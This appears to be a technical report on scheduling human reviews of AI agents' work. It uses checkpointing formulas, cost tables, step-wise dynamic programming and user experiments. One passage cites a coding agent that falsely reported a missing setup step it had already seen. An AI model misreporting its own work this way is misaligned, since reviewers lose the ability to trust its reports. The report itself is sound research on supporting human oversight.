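By the simple formula, the overhead is 2√(V/μ), so quadrupling an agent's horizon halves both the overhead and the number of reviews needed per hour of work. The exact figures for a 10-minute review follow this pattern closely once the overhead is small. The overhead is 87% at a one-hour horizon, 39% at four hours, 18% at 16 hours, 14% at 27 hours and 7% at 108 hours.

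At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the overhead therefore halves about every seven months. If the trend continues, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would reach 108 hours around the end of June 2027, and reviews would be five hours apart. Other estimates of the trend are slower. For example, the January update from METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, which would halve the overhead every 8.6 months.

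Forecasts of horizons are uncertain, but they are more useful for planning reviews than for most other purposes because the review interval grows only with the square root of the horizon. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. For 10-minute reviews, that range corresponds to intervals of only 1.8 to 3.0 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

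The halving depends on V staying fixed. If agents take on harder work as they improve, each review may take longer, and if V doubles along with the horizon, there is no gain. The time spent reading doesn't shrink either. Even if the overhead falls, a team will spend more hours on reviews each month if it more than doubles the work it gives its agents every seven months.

### When agent work is cheaper than review time

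Counting all hours equally amounts to assuming that an hour of agent work costs as much as an hour of the reviewer's time. Usually it costs far less. Let V be the price of one review and a the price of an hour of agent work. Each hour of useful work then costs

a + V/W + aW/μ

where the second term is the price of reviews and the third is the price of redone work. The lowest point is at

W = √(μV/a)

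So if the cost of agent work falls to a quarter of what it was, the best interval between reviews doubles. Reviews reduce how much work has to be redone, and when that work is cheap, it isn't worth paying a person to prevent much of it. The exact formula works here too, with V/a in place of V.

If a reviewer costs $150 an hour, a 10-minute review costs $25. If the agent makes 80 calls to its model per hour of human work, at 22 cents each, the calls cost $17.60 per hour of work. V/a is then 1.4 hours. With a μ of 39 hours, the simple formula gives an interval of 7.4 hours and the exact one gives 6.8. The table shows how the interval changes with the price of a call.

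| Price per model call | Price per hour of agent work | Best interval | Total cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $1.60 | 18 hours | $4.70 |
| 22 cents | $17.60 | 6.8 hours | $25 |
| 55 cents | $44 | 4.4 hours | $56 |
| $1.88 | $150 | 2.5 hours | $171 |

The bottom row reproduces the earlier result because the agent in that row costs as much as the reviewer. In the top row, the overhead is 195% of the price of the agent's work, yet the finished work costs less than in any other row. When the agent's and reviewer's prices differ this much, cost per useful hour is a better measure than percentage overhead, and a high percentage is no reason to avoid an agent.

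With an agent that costs $17.60 an hour, the 40-hour task costs about $1,010 with six reviews, the cheapest schedule, and about $1,180 with sixteen, the best spacing for equal hours. A single review at the end brings it to about $2,040. A person doing the task at $150 an hour would cost $6,000. The equal-hours spacing costs only 16% more than the cheapest schedule, even though its intervals are less than half as long, so a team that doesn't know what its agent costs could use it without overspending by much.

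### Why deadlines shorten the interval

A long interval saves money but risks more redone work, which takes time even when it costs little. If only the finishing time matters, V is the amount of work the agent could have done while it waited for the review. An agent that works five times as fast as a person could do 50 minutes of a person's work during a 10-minute wait. With a μ of 39 hours, the best interval is 5.3 hours of work, or a little over an hour of running time.

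The deadline cuts the review interval from 18 hours to 5.3 for the agent that costs $1.60 per hour of work, and from 6.8 hours to 5.3 for the $17.60 agent. It makes the interval slightly longer for the $44 agent. A deadline shortens the interval if an hour of the reviewer's time costs more than an hour of the agent's running time. At five times human speed, the $44 agent costs $220 for each hour it runs, which is more than the reviewer costs per hour.

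When a task has a deadline, the spread of finishing times also matters, and long intervals between reviews make it wider. Suppose the $1.60 agent has 12 hours to finish the 40-hour task, which takes it 8 hours of running time if nothing goes wrong. The cheapest schedule has two stretches of 20 hours' work and costs about $190 on average, but a single error makes the task late, so the chance of meeting the deadline is 36%. With eight stretches, the task can still finish on time if two of them fail. This raises the chance of meeting the deadline to 89% and the average cost to about $300.

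The same problem arises when many agents work in parallel and the project has to wait for the slowest. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give an example with 300 parallel computing jobs of 10 hours each. Each job has a 0.5% chance of a crash, and a save takes 6 minutes. Young's formula gives an interval of about 20 hours, so each job should save only once, at its end, which is the best policy for a single job. But at least one of the 300 jobs will probably crash, and the full set takes more than 14 hours on average to finish. Four extra saves per job reduce that average to below 12.75 hours, although each job takes slightly longer when nothing goes wrong. Someone who needs every part of an agent project before starting the next stage should therefore review each part more often than Young's formula gives for that part alone.

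### Which input matters most

If missed errors stay visible to later reviews, the overhead is about 2√(V/(rμ)). Halving the review time, doubling μ or doubling the recall would each reduce it by 29%, so the inputs differ mainly in how uncertain they are. The table starts from a μ of 20 hours, 15-minute reviews and 80% recall, then changes one input at a time. It uses the exact formula with rμ in place of μ, which is approximate when recall is below 100%.

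| What changes | Value | Best interval | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ 20 hours, V 15 minutes, r 80% | 1.9 hours | 27% |
| μ, well-specified software | 10 to 40 hours | 1.3 to 2.7 hours | 40% to 19% |
| μ, delegated research tasks | 40 minutes to 5 hours | 16 to 53 minutes | 219% to 60% |
| V | 5 minutes to 1 hour | 1.1 to 3.5 hours | 15% to 60% |
| r | 50% to 100% | 1.5 to 2.1 hours | 36% to 24% |

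The kind of work matters most, because it can change μ by a factor of 60. Review time matters second most and is the input a team can most easily change. Recall has the smallest effect on overhead, but it is more important than that suggests, because overhead excludes the harm from errors that no review catches.

Uncertainty about μ can make the predicted overhead badly wrong, but choosing a review interval from the wrong μ adds little overhead. With 10-minute reviews and a perfect reviewer, Cotra's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an interval of 1.6 hours and a predicted overhead of 21%. If the true horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of the 95% range, the overhead at that interval is 36%, compared with 33% at the best interval for that horizon. If it is 66 hours, the top of the range, the overhead is 12%, compared with a minimum of 9%. In either case, choosing the interval from the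 wrong horizon would add only three or four percentage points.

Using one interval for all tasks raises overhead somewhat when the tasks differ a lot. Suppose again that half of an agent's work is easy, with a μ of 100 hours, and half is hard, with a μ of 5 hours. With 10-minute reviews, the best intervals are 4 hours for easy work and 50 minutes for hard work, and the average overhead is 25%. The best single interval is about 67 minutes, which raises the overhead to 30%. Sorting the tasks beforehand would therefore reduce overhead by 5 percentage points, if someone could do it reliably.

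Results from an automatic monitor also fit the idea that hard tasks need closer review. *Cadence* (2026) used a language model to inspect a coding agent's recent work at fixed intervals and give it advice, on 300 software repair tasks. On the 155 tasks the agent had failed without a monitor, its success rate was 24% with an inspection interval of 3 and 14% with an interval of 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, its success rate tended to rise with longer intervals. But the monitor gave advice and didn't send work back, so the agent's failures on these easier tasks may have come from bad advice, which the formula doesn't include.

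### When the interval is too close to μ

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues derive their formula assuming that the work between two checks takes at least about ten times as long as the fixed costs. For the simple formula W = √(μV), W/V equals μ/W, so this means W is at most a tenth of μ. When W is a tenth of μ, the formula predicts an overhead of 20%, and the exact value is 21.5%.

The looser limit given earlier was a predicted overhead of about a third. Overhead reaches that limit when the review interval is a sixth of μ, and the exact overhead there is 38%. In this section's first table, all three review times in the bottom row stay within the limit, but in the 12-hour row only the 10-minute review does. For delegated research tasks, even 10-minute reviews exceed it, so the exact formula is safer for ordinary work.

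The simple formula fails most clearly for very cheap agents. As the price a approaches zero, √(μV/a) grows without limit, whereas the exact interval stays below μ. In stretches longer than μ, most attempts contain an error, and the reviewer has to check one failed attempt after another. The reviewer's time per hour of useful work is

(V/W) · e^(W/μ)

which is lowest at W = μ, where it equals eV/μ, or about 2.7V/μ.

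A person needs one hour to do an hour's work by hand, so even at this minimum, an agent saves its reviewer time only if V is less than μ/e, or about 37% of μ. With a μ of 40 minutes, reviews have to take less than 15 minutes. If a review takes an hour, the agent needs a μ of at least 2.7 hours.

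## Choosing review points in tasks made of separate steps

The formulas so far allow a review at any moment and use one error rate for the whole task. But much agent work comes in separate steps, such as finding a product, adding it to a cart and paying for it. There may be nothing to judge halfway through a step, and some steps go wrong more often than others. Zhou and colleagues built a model to decide, after each step, whether the agent should continue or a person should review the work.

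### How people look for an agent's mistakes

To find out what a review involves, Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). Each person supervised five tasks: booking travel, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

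Nearly everyone worked in the same order. They *confirmed* the result by comparing it with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's history from the start until they found the first wrong step. Then they *corrected* the agent by telling it what to change, and it *redid* the work from that step onwards. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included correction.

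The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one hotel booking, the log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. In three of the Overcooked trials, people saw that something had gone wrong but never found the first mistake, because the agent kept going and they expected it to repair the problem later. In two of the spreadsheet trials, people fixed the file themselves because the errors were minor and unlikely to affect later steps.

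Seven of the eight participants disliked reviewing only at the end. Checking every step wasn't popular either, and one said they would rather have done the task by hand.

### The expected time between reviews

The model has four inputs, which can differ from step to step:

- the probability p that the agent gets the step right
- the time V that a person needs to confirm the work at a review
- the time t_d to inspect one step during diagnosis
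- the time t_r for the agent to redo one step

Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next review comes after step j. If all the steps in between are right, the agent continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects the m − i steps up to and including the error, and the agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from the error to the review. Everything before step m is kept. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is then

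T(i, j) = V + P(no error) · F(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [(m − i)·t_d + (j − m + 1)·t_r + F(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. F(j) is the expected remaining time after step j if all later reviews are at the best points, so F(i) is the smallest T(i, j) for any choice of j.

The formula omits the time the agent takes to do each step once, which is the same for every schedule. It also omits the time a person spends explaining corrections, because every error has to be corrected eventually and the expected number of corrections doesn't depend on when reviews happen.

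F appears on both sides, so the calculation starts at the end of the task, where F is zero because no work remains. From the second-to-last step, the only choice is to finish and review. From the step before that, the program calculates the expected time for each of two choices and keeps the smaller. It repeats this back to the start. Dynamic programming, as this method is called, is fast because it reuses the answers for later steps. A 16-step task with a compulsory review at the end has 32,768 possible schedules, but the program has to compare only 136 pairs of steps.

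### The end of a five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task whose steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

Start from step 4. The agent does step 5 and a person reviews it. There is a 15% chance of an error, which costs one unit of inspection and one of redoing, and then the agent is back at step 4:

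F(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + F(4)), which gives F(4) = 1.53

From step 3, the next review can come after step 4 or after step 5. If the agent goes straight to step 5, the first error is at step 4 with probability 0.15 and at step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275:

T = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), which gives T = 2.39

If the agent always stops for a review at step 4:

T = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T), which gives T = 3.06

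So it is better to skip the review at step 4. That review would save an average of 0.28 units: one unit of redone work if step 4 is wrong, and one unit of inspection if step 5 is the first wrong step. But when step 4 is right, which is 85% of the time, the review adds one unit of confirming. The review would be worthwhile only if confirming took less than about a third of a unit.

(In the paper's own figure, the best schedule also stops at steps 2 and 3. The equation as printed doesn't give those stops. From step 2, going straight to the end takes 3.22 units, against about 3.7 with a stop at step 3. The software behind the figure may count some costs differently.)

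### Comparison with the continuous formula

If all steps are alike, the model reduces to a square-root formula. Let ε be the share of steps the agent gets wrong. With a review every n steps, confirming costs V/n per step. An error falls halfway through the stretch on average, so the person inspects about half of the n steps and the agent redoes about half. The best spacing is

n = √(2V/(ε(t_d + t_r)))

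When inspecting a step takes as long as redoing it, as in the five-step example, this becomes √(μV), with μ and V measured in steps. This is the same interval as for silent errors with a full redo, because inspection and redone work always add up to the same total. An earlier error means less inspection but more redoing, so keeping the good work saves no time. With an error rate of 15%, the formula gives a spacing of 2.6 steps. Only two steps remain after step 3, so the formula would also lead to a single review at the end.

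Image editing is a longer example. Zhou and colleagues put its success rate at 91% per step, with 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. The square-root formula gives a spacing of 4.1 steps. For a 12-step task, the recursion puts the reviews after steps 4, 8 and 12. The table shows the expected total time for different fixed schedules. These totals include the 120 seconds the agent takes to do every step once.

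| Review after every | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| step | 267 seconds |
| 2 steps | 215 seconds |
| 3 steps | 202 seconds |
| 4 steps | 200 seconds |
| 6 steps | 204 seconds |
| 12 steps (end only) | 236 seconds |

As with the continuous formula, spacings close to the best one take nearly the same time. One extra review halfway through gives almost 90% of the possible time saving.

Unlike the formula, the recursion fits the reviews to the length of the task, so a ten-step version of the same task gets stretches of four, three and three steps. It can also use a different success rate for every step. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues gave four middle steps a success rate of 75% and the others 90% or 95%. The best schedule had more reviews around the four weak steps.

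When the steps are alike, the number of reviews matters much more than their positions. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed reviews at random, with 5,000 runs for each average number of reviews. The best random schedules took only slightly longer than their model's schedule, which used the same number of reviews.

### Older results for chains of computing tasks

*On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (Toueg and Babaoğlu, 1983) solved a similar problem four decades earlier for a program made of n tasks that run one after another. The program can save its state only between tasks, because there may be far too much data to save in the middle of one. Each task has its own running time, and each possible save point has its own times for saving and for going back. A dynamic programming algorithm finds the save points that give the program the shortest expected running time.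 The computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of tasks, or with its square if the points that take longer to save never take less time to return to.

Toueg and Babaoğlu analysed failures that are detected immediately and failures that are detected at the end of the task in which they happen. Neither kind takes extra work to detect, so the only decision is where to save. Benoit and colleagues extended the dynamic program to silent errors, which can only be detected by a check that takes extra work, so their version is the closest computing counterpart to human reviews between steps. After a failed check, their program returns to the last verified save, whereas the reviewers that Zhou and colleagues observed traced the first error and kept the work before it.

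*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economics paper, also uses a dynamic program to find which steps of a workflow a firm should have people do by hand and where each chain of AI-run steps should end. The program's running time again grows with the square of the number of steps.

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a simpler rule for programs that repeat the same chain of tasks thousands of times. The program saves at the end of the current task once the work since the last save exceeds √(2μC). This rule performed satisfactorily in a wide range of cases. The equivalent for an agent on a very long task would be to review at the first natural stopping point after √(μV) hours of work. Waiting for that point adds little overhead. If the best interval is two hours and the step ends 20 minutes late, the overhead rises by about 1% relative to its minimum.

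### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with a single review at the end. The 48 participants, recruited at a university, supervised a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes the experimenters had set in advance.

| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds |
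| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds |

Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with reviews along the way and once with a review only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place, and the errors were copied from failures of real agents. A seventh trial had no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

Reviews along the way cut the average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. (The published averages are slightly inconsistent. Giving the three kinds of task equal weight gives 273 and 235 seconds, but the saving is still about 14%.) Afterwards, 81% of participants preferred reviews along the way and 15% preferred a single review at the end. Most disagreed that the extra reviews had disrupted their work.

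Reviews along the way cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. With a single review at the end, an early mistake means redoing almost the whole task. A late mistake leaves little to redo, and the reviews before it find nothing. The experimenters spread the errors over early, middle and late steps. If real errors cluster near the start, as they did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, reviews along the way would save more than the experiment's average.

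Each confirmation took 38% less time when there were several instead of one at the end, because participants had fewer steps to look over. So part of the time for a review grows with the amount of work, although the experimenters assumed a constant time when they set the schedules. If the end review covered 12 steps and the others covered four each, less than half of the time for the end review was fixed. Only the fixed part affects the best spacing, so schedules based on a constant review time may have had too few reviews.

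Most of the time saved was time spent waiting for the agent, which took up 78% of the average trial, compared with 13% for confirming and 9% for diagnosis. Reviews along the way reduced redone work by 22% and diagnosis by 17%. Because diagnosis was already short, that reduction saved only about four seconds per task, and participants spent more time confirming in total. Someone who watches the agent throughout saves the full 36 seconds, but someone who does other work in the meantime may save no time and would be interrupted more often. Participants described searching through a whole task for an error as confusing, so the extra reviews may have made the work easier even if they didn't save the person time.

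### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment compared the model's review points only with a single review at the end. The results show that several reviews can be better than one, but not that the model finds better review points than a simple rule such as "review every four steps". The table for image editing suggests that a test would find almost no difference between the model and that rule. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules in simulations, but those simulations share the model's assumptions about how people behave.

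Participants in the image-editing study also saved less time than the model predicts. With the times above, a review every four steps should save 15% compared with one at the end, or 14% if every run has exactly one error, but participants saved 7%. They averaged 233 seconds with a single review, close to the predicted 236, but 216 seconds with several reviews, compared with the predicted 200. The difference could come from the schedule used in the study or from participants handling the extra reviews less efficiently than the model assumes.

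Planting one error in each compared run probably didn't distort the average much, because the expected number of errors per run at the stated success rates is about 1.2. About a third of runs would have no error on the first attempt, and others would have several. But because every compared run contained an error, participants had good reason to look for one. People who supervise a reliable agent for weeks may look less carefully.

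The experimenters also used fixed success rates and average review times for each kind of task. In practice, someone would have to estimate these for every step of a new task and update them as the work goes on. The participants' judgement was a poor guide. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected to need few reviews, although it had the highest error rate per step.

The most important limitation is that agents have become much more reliable on tasks of this length. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on desktop computers, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in an earlier version, which take about 30 steps. If the error rate is constant, the agent makes an error in about 0.6% of steps, compared with 7% to 12.5% in the experiment. With that error rate and the image-editing times, the best spacing between reviews is 16 steps, and a second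 review is worthwhile only in tasks longer than about 23 steps. An agent this reliable would probably need only the review at the end for all three kinds of task in the experiment.

The problem returns with longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls for each. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original tests, fully completed 20.6% of them. If Opus 4.8 also takes about 318 steps per task, its error rate is roughly 0.5% per step, nearly the same as on the short tasks. If confirming still takes only 10 seconds, the formula gives a review about every 17 steps, or 18 reviews per task. Confirming 17 steps of office work would surely take longer, so the best number of reviews would be smaller.

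These tasks also break the model's assumption that a step stays correct once a person has confirmed it. In some tasks, an email arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. An expense claim that was right at the last review can then be wrong at the next, even though the agent has made no mistake in between.

Newer agents can also start a review themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that asks questions while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and that waits for a reply before consequential decisions. It earned 72.6% of the available points on an offline subset of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but this score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it can't be converted into an error rate per step. An agent can ask about uncertainties it notices, but not about a wrong date that it believes it entered correctly. A current test of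 scheduled reviews would need to compare them with an agent that already asks for help and with a single review at the end.

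## When the gaps between reviews should be unequal

The review formulas give one interval for the whole task. Equal gaps are best if the hazard rate and the time a review takes both stay constant. Computing centres had long saved work at equal intervals. *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, by Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues, later gave what they believed was the first rigorous proof that this is optimal under a constant hazard rate. They saw no reason why the best schedule for other patterns of failure should use equal intervals.

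*The Critical Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar result for a different problem: where to inspect a long process so that people can trace the outcome back to the step responsible. The inspections should be evenly spaced if every step loses information at the same rate. Otherwise, the spacing depends on how much information the process has lost since the last inspection.

Either condition can fail for an agent. A reviewer may reread the whole draft each time, so later reviews take longer, and the risk of an error may change as the work goes on. Even if both conditions hold, a reviewer learns from each review how error-prone the agent is on this task, which can change the best time for the next review.

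### When each review covers the whole draft

People who review a report or a web page often look at everything written so far, because they can't judge the new part alone. Luo and Ding worked out the best schedule for this case in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. In their model, an agent builds something in T stages and a person can review it K times. The person knows what they want, but the agent has only the initial instructions, so its work drifts from the person's intention until the next review. At each review, the person comments on the whole draft and the agent revises it.

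Nobody sends the agent back to redo a stretch. Drift makes the final product worse instead of costing time, so the model weighs the quality of the product against the effort of reviewing it. The main assumptions are:

- The expected error in a new part depends only on how many stages the agent has worked since the last review, and it grows with that number.
- The first review of a part leaves a fixed share κ of its error, and later reviews don't reduce it further.
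- A review costs more the later it comes, because there is more to read.

Under these assumptions, the gaps before successive reviews should never shrink. If a gap of four stages comes before a gap of two, swapping them leaves the agent's total drift and the timing of every other review unchanged, but the review between the two gaps comes two stages earlier and takes less work. The same swap improves any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it. The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after the last review, though most people would put the last review at the end.

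The theorem allows equal gaps. If reviewing takes almost no effort, Luo and Ding show that the gaps before reviews should differ by at most one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough with the length of the draft, all K reviews should come in the first K stages.

They also give an algorithm for finding the best schedule, assuming that the error grows in proportion to the number of stages since the last review and the cost of a review in proportion to the length of the draft. The ratio of these two rates is η, so a high η means that reading is expensive compared with drift. The algorithm starts with one stage before each review and none after the last. It then hands out the remaining stages one at a time, always to the gap where an extra stage adds the least cost:

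- κ(d + 1) + η·m for a gap of d stages with m reviews still to come
- d + 1 for the stretch after the last review

The term η·m is there because a longer gap delays every later review, and each of them then has one more stage to read.

Take ten stages and three reviews, with κ = 0.5 and η = 0.5. The first spare stage adds 2.5, 2 or 1.5 to the total cost if it goes before the first, second or third review, but only 1 if it goes at the end, so it goes there. Placing the other spare stages the same way gives reviews after stages 1, 4 and 8, with a total cost of 18. Several of these choices are ties, so reviews after stages 2, 4 and 8, or after 2, 5 and 8, give the same total. The last of these schedules is almost evenly spaced. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 would raise the total to 28. At these settings, avoiding a late start matters much more than making the gaps grow.

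### Tests on literature reviews and web pages

Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews, and one with no reviews, on two kinds of ten-stage task. In the first, a DeepSeek language model wrote the related work section for each of 40 research papers from the paper's title and abstract, one paragraph per stage. A stronger DeepSeek model acted as the human reviewer, with access to the paper's real section, and also scored the results for coverage and accuracy. In the second, the agent built each of ten web pages section by section from a short prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as reviewer and judge, using a design document that the agent never saw.

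Scores run from 1 to 10, with standard errors after the ± sign. Reviewing effort is the number of tokens the reviewer read in the first task and the sum of the stage numbers in the second.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: cost | Related work: score | Web pages: cost | Web pages: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
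| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Three reviews were better than none, whenever they took place. For related work, the five schedules scored within 0.2 points of each other, which is about the size of the standard errors, so there is no sign that timing affected quality. Late reviews necessarily used more resources because the draft was longer by then.

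Timing did seem to matter for the web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the highest score, beating the late schedule by more than a point at less than half the cost. But the nearly even schedule of 2, 5 and 8 scored only 0.18 points lower, which is within the margin of error, and it scored higher than 1, 4 and 9, whose gaps grow more.

These results are weak evidence for growing gaps. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 breaks the theorem's condition, and its late first review alone could explain its low score on the web pages.

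Luo and Ding also looked for values of κ and η that would make their algorithm return the best-performing schedules. For related-work sections, κ had to be below about 0.31, meaning that a review removes more than two-thirds of the error. For web pages, it had to be at least 0.67, meaning that a review removes no more than a third. Scores needn't track the model's error exactly, but these values suggest that reviews would improve the related-work sections more, when in fact reviews improved the web pages far more. The experiments didn't measure κ separately.

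### Rereading costs more than bad spacing

The same idea works in the time-based model, where the agent redoes any stretch that fails its review. If a review after x hours of work takes v0 + v1x hours, the best gap at that point is roughly

W = √(μ(v0 + v1x))

so the gaps grow with the square root of the draft's length once reading takes up most of the review.

The reviewer in the earlier example needs 5 minutes to get back into the task and 5 minutes to read each hour's work, with an error every 16 hours. If they reread everything at each review, a 20-hour task takes 32.4 hours on average with six equally spaced reviews, the best number for equal gaps. Seven reviews, after 1.5, 3.5, 6, 9, 12.5, 16 and 20 hours of work, reduce the average to 32.1 hours, about 20 minutes less.

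Reading only the new part at each review would bring it down to about 25 hours, so what the reviewer reads matters far more here than how the reviews are spaced. In Luo and Ding's model, rereading old parts also adds work without any benefit, because only the first review of a part reduces its error.

Rereading gives real reviewers a second chance to catch errors they missed. A reasonable compromise is to read only the new part at each review until the last, and then read the whole draft. All the reviews but the last then take about the same effort, so there is little reason to make the gaps unequal.

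### When the risk falls as the work goes on

Hamilton's curves suggested that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves. If the rate falls, the best spacing between reviews depends on whether a review interrupts the decline.

Suppose first that it doesn't, so the risk depends only on how far the task has progressed. If the hazard rate after t hours is h(t), then reviews and redone work at that point cost V/W + h(t)·W per hour, and the best gap is

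W = √(V/h(t))

*A variational calculus approach to optimal checkpoint placement* (Ling, Mi and Lin, 2001) derives the equivalent rule for saves on computers, in which the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* uses the same mathematics for failures that stay hidden until a check, and treats the checks as a density that can vary over time. The loss in that paper comes from leaving a failure undetected, whereas the loss with an agent is the work it has to redo.

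For a Weibull curve with scale s and shape κ (unrelated to Luo and Ding's κ), the hazard rate is κt^(κ−1)/s^κ. The best gap after t hours is therefore

W = √(V·s^κ·t^(1−κ)/κ)

For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a shape of 0.6, the lowest that Hamilton found for leading models, the scale s is about 50 hours. If each review takes 10 minutes, reviews should come after about 1.5, 3.5, 5.8 and 8.3 hours, and by the fortieth hour they should be 3.6 hours apart. The gaps lengthen slowly because W grows only with the fifth root of t at this shape, so the gap doubles only when t is 32 times as large.

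Lengthening the gaps as the task goes on saves little. It multiplies the overhead of the best equal gaps by 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the shape, whatever the length of the task. This saves 3% of the overhead at a shape of 0.6, or about nine minutes on a 40-hour task, and 0.1% at a shape of 0.9. At 0.37, Hamilton's figure for humans, it would save 11%.

Simulations of large computers have found much bigger gains. *Checkpointing strategies to protect parallel jobs from non-memoryless fail-stop errors* (Benoit, Perotin and colleagues, 2022) tested a strategy that recalculates the gaps after each failure from the age of every processor. When failures were concentrated in a processor's early life, with a Weibull shape of 0.5 for example, jobs finished 1.9 times as fast on average as under Young's formula, and up to 4.2 times as fast on newly installed machines. New machines probably gain most because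 all their processors are still in the early period when failures are frequent, while Young's formula uses the long-run average failure rate. If so, the error is mainly in the value of μ. An agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by estimating μ from long tasks and using it for the first hour.

### When each review restarts the risk

A review may also return the agent to the risky early period. This could happen if the agent starts a new session after each review with only a summary of the work so far, or moves on to a part of the task that it has to understand from scratch. Every stretch then carries the same risk, so the gaps should be equal again, but their length changes. A stretch of W hours fails with a probability of about (W/s)^κ, which gives

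overhead = V/W + (W/s)^κ

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gap:

W = (V·s^κ/κ)^(1/(1+κ))

The table applies this to a 27-hour horizon and 10-minute reviews. A shape of 1 means that risk is constant, and a shape above 1 means that it rises within each stretch.

| Weibull shape κ | Best gap | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 hours | 23% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 hours | 15% |
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 13% |
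| 1.4 | 3.3 hours | 9% |

As the shape falls from 1 to 0.6, the best gap changes little but the overhead nearly doubles. A manager who assumed a constant rate and reviewed every 2.5 hours would lose only half a percentage point from the wrong gap, but would set the overhead budget 10 points too low.

The overhead is so much higher because the agent never gets past the risky early period, whereas its 27-hour horizon reflects how well it does late in long tasks. At a shape of 0.6, it fails 13% of its 1.9-hour stretches, compared with 5% at a constant hazard rate. By the simple formula, an agent with a constant hazard rate and a 9-hour horizon would have the same overhead. For a team choosing between agents, the success rate on tasks about as long as one review interval is therefore a better guide than the horizon.

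Computing centres face a similar choice after a crash, between restarting only the failed processor and rebooting all of them. Bougeret and colleagues showed that with a Weibull shape below 1, rebooting everything makes the next crash come sooner on average, because it returns processors that have proved reliable to their risky early period. By the same logic, if an agent's risk falls during a session, the reviewer should let the session continue after a successful review.

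If the risk rises instead, starting a new session helps. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had noticed that an agent hallucinates more after working past a certain point. This is one person's impression, and participants in that study rarely watched their agents work. But if the impression is right and the agent has to stay in one session, the gaps between reviews should get shorter. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* similarly shows that the best intervals between equipment inspections shrink for a class of failure patterns in which risk rises with age.

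Nobody appears to have measured whether an agent's risk of error starts over after each review. Until someone does, the safest adjustment is to put the first review early, after an hour or two. In the 48-person experiment by Zhou and colleagues, extra reviews saved the most time when the error came early.

### Learning from the run itself

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file at the wrong address, although an earlier search had shown it the right one. The attempt failed harmlessly, but later the agent reported that a setup step was missing when it had already seen the code for that step. Someone who noticed the first mistake might reasonably have checked the agent's later claims more closely. The paper treats the reviewer's task as deciding how much effort to spend on checking, when to take control and when to hand it back.

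The mixture of easy and hard tasks shows how much a reviewer can learn. Suppose again that half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with one error every 100 hours, and half are hard, with one every 5 hours. The reviewer can't tell which kind this is. Before the first review, the average rate is 0.105 errors per hour, and with 10-minute reviews the simple formula gives a gap of 76 minutes. Each review that finds nothing makes it more likely that the task is easy:

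| Work reviewed without an error | Chance that the task is hard | Next gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 76 minutes |
| 5 hours | 28% | 98 minutes |
| 10 hours | 13% | 2.2 hours |
| 20 hours | 2% | 3.4 hours |

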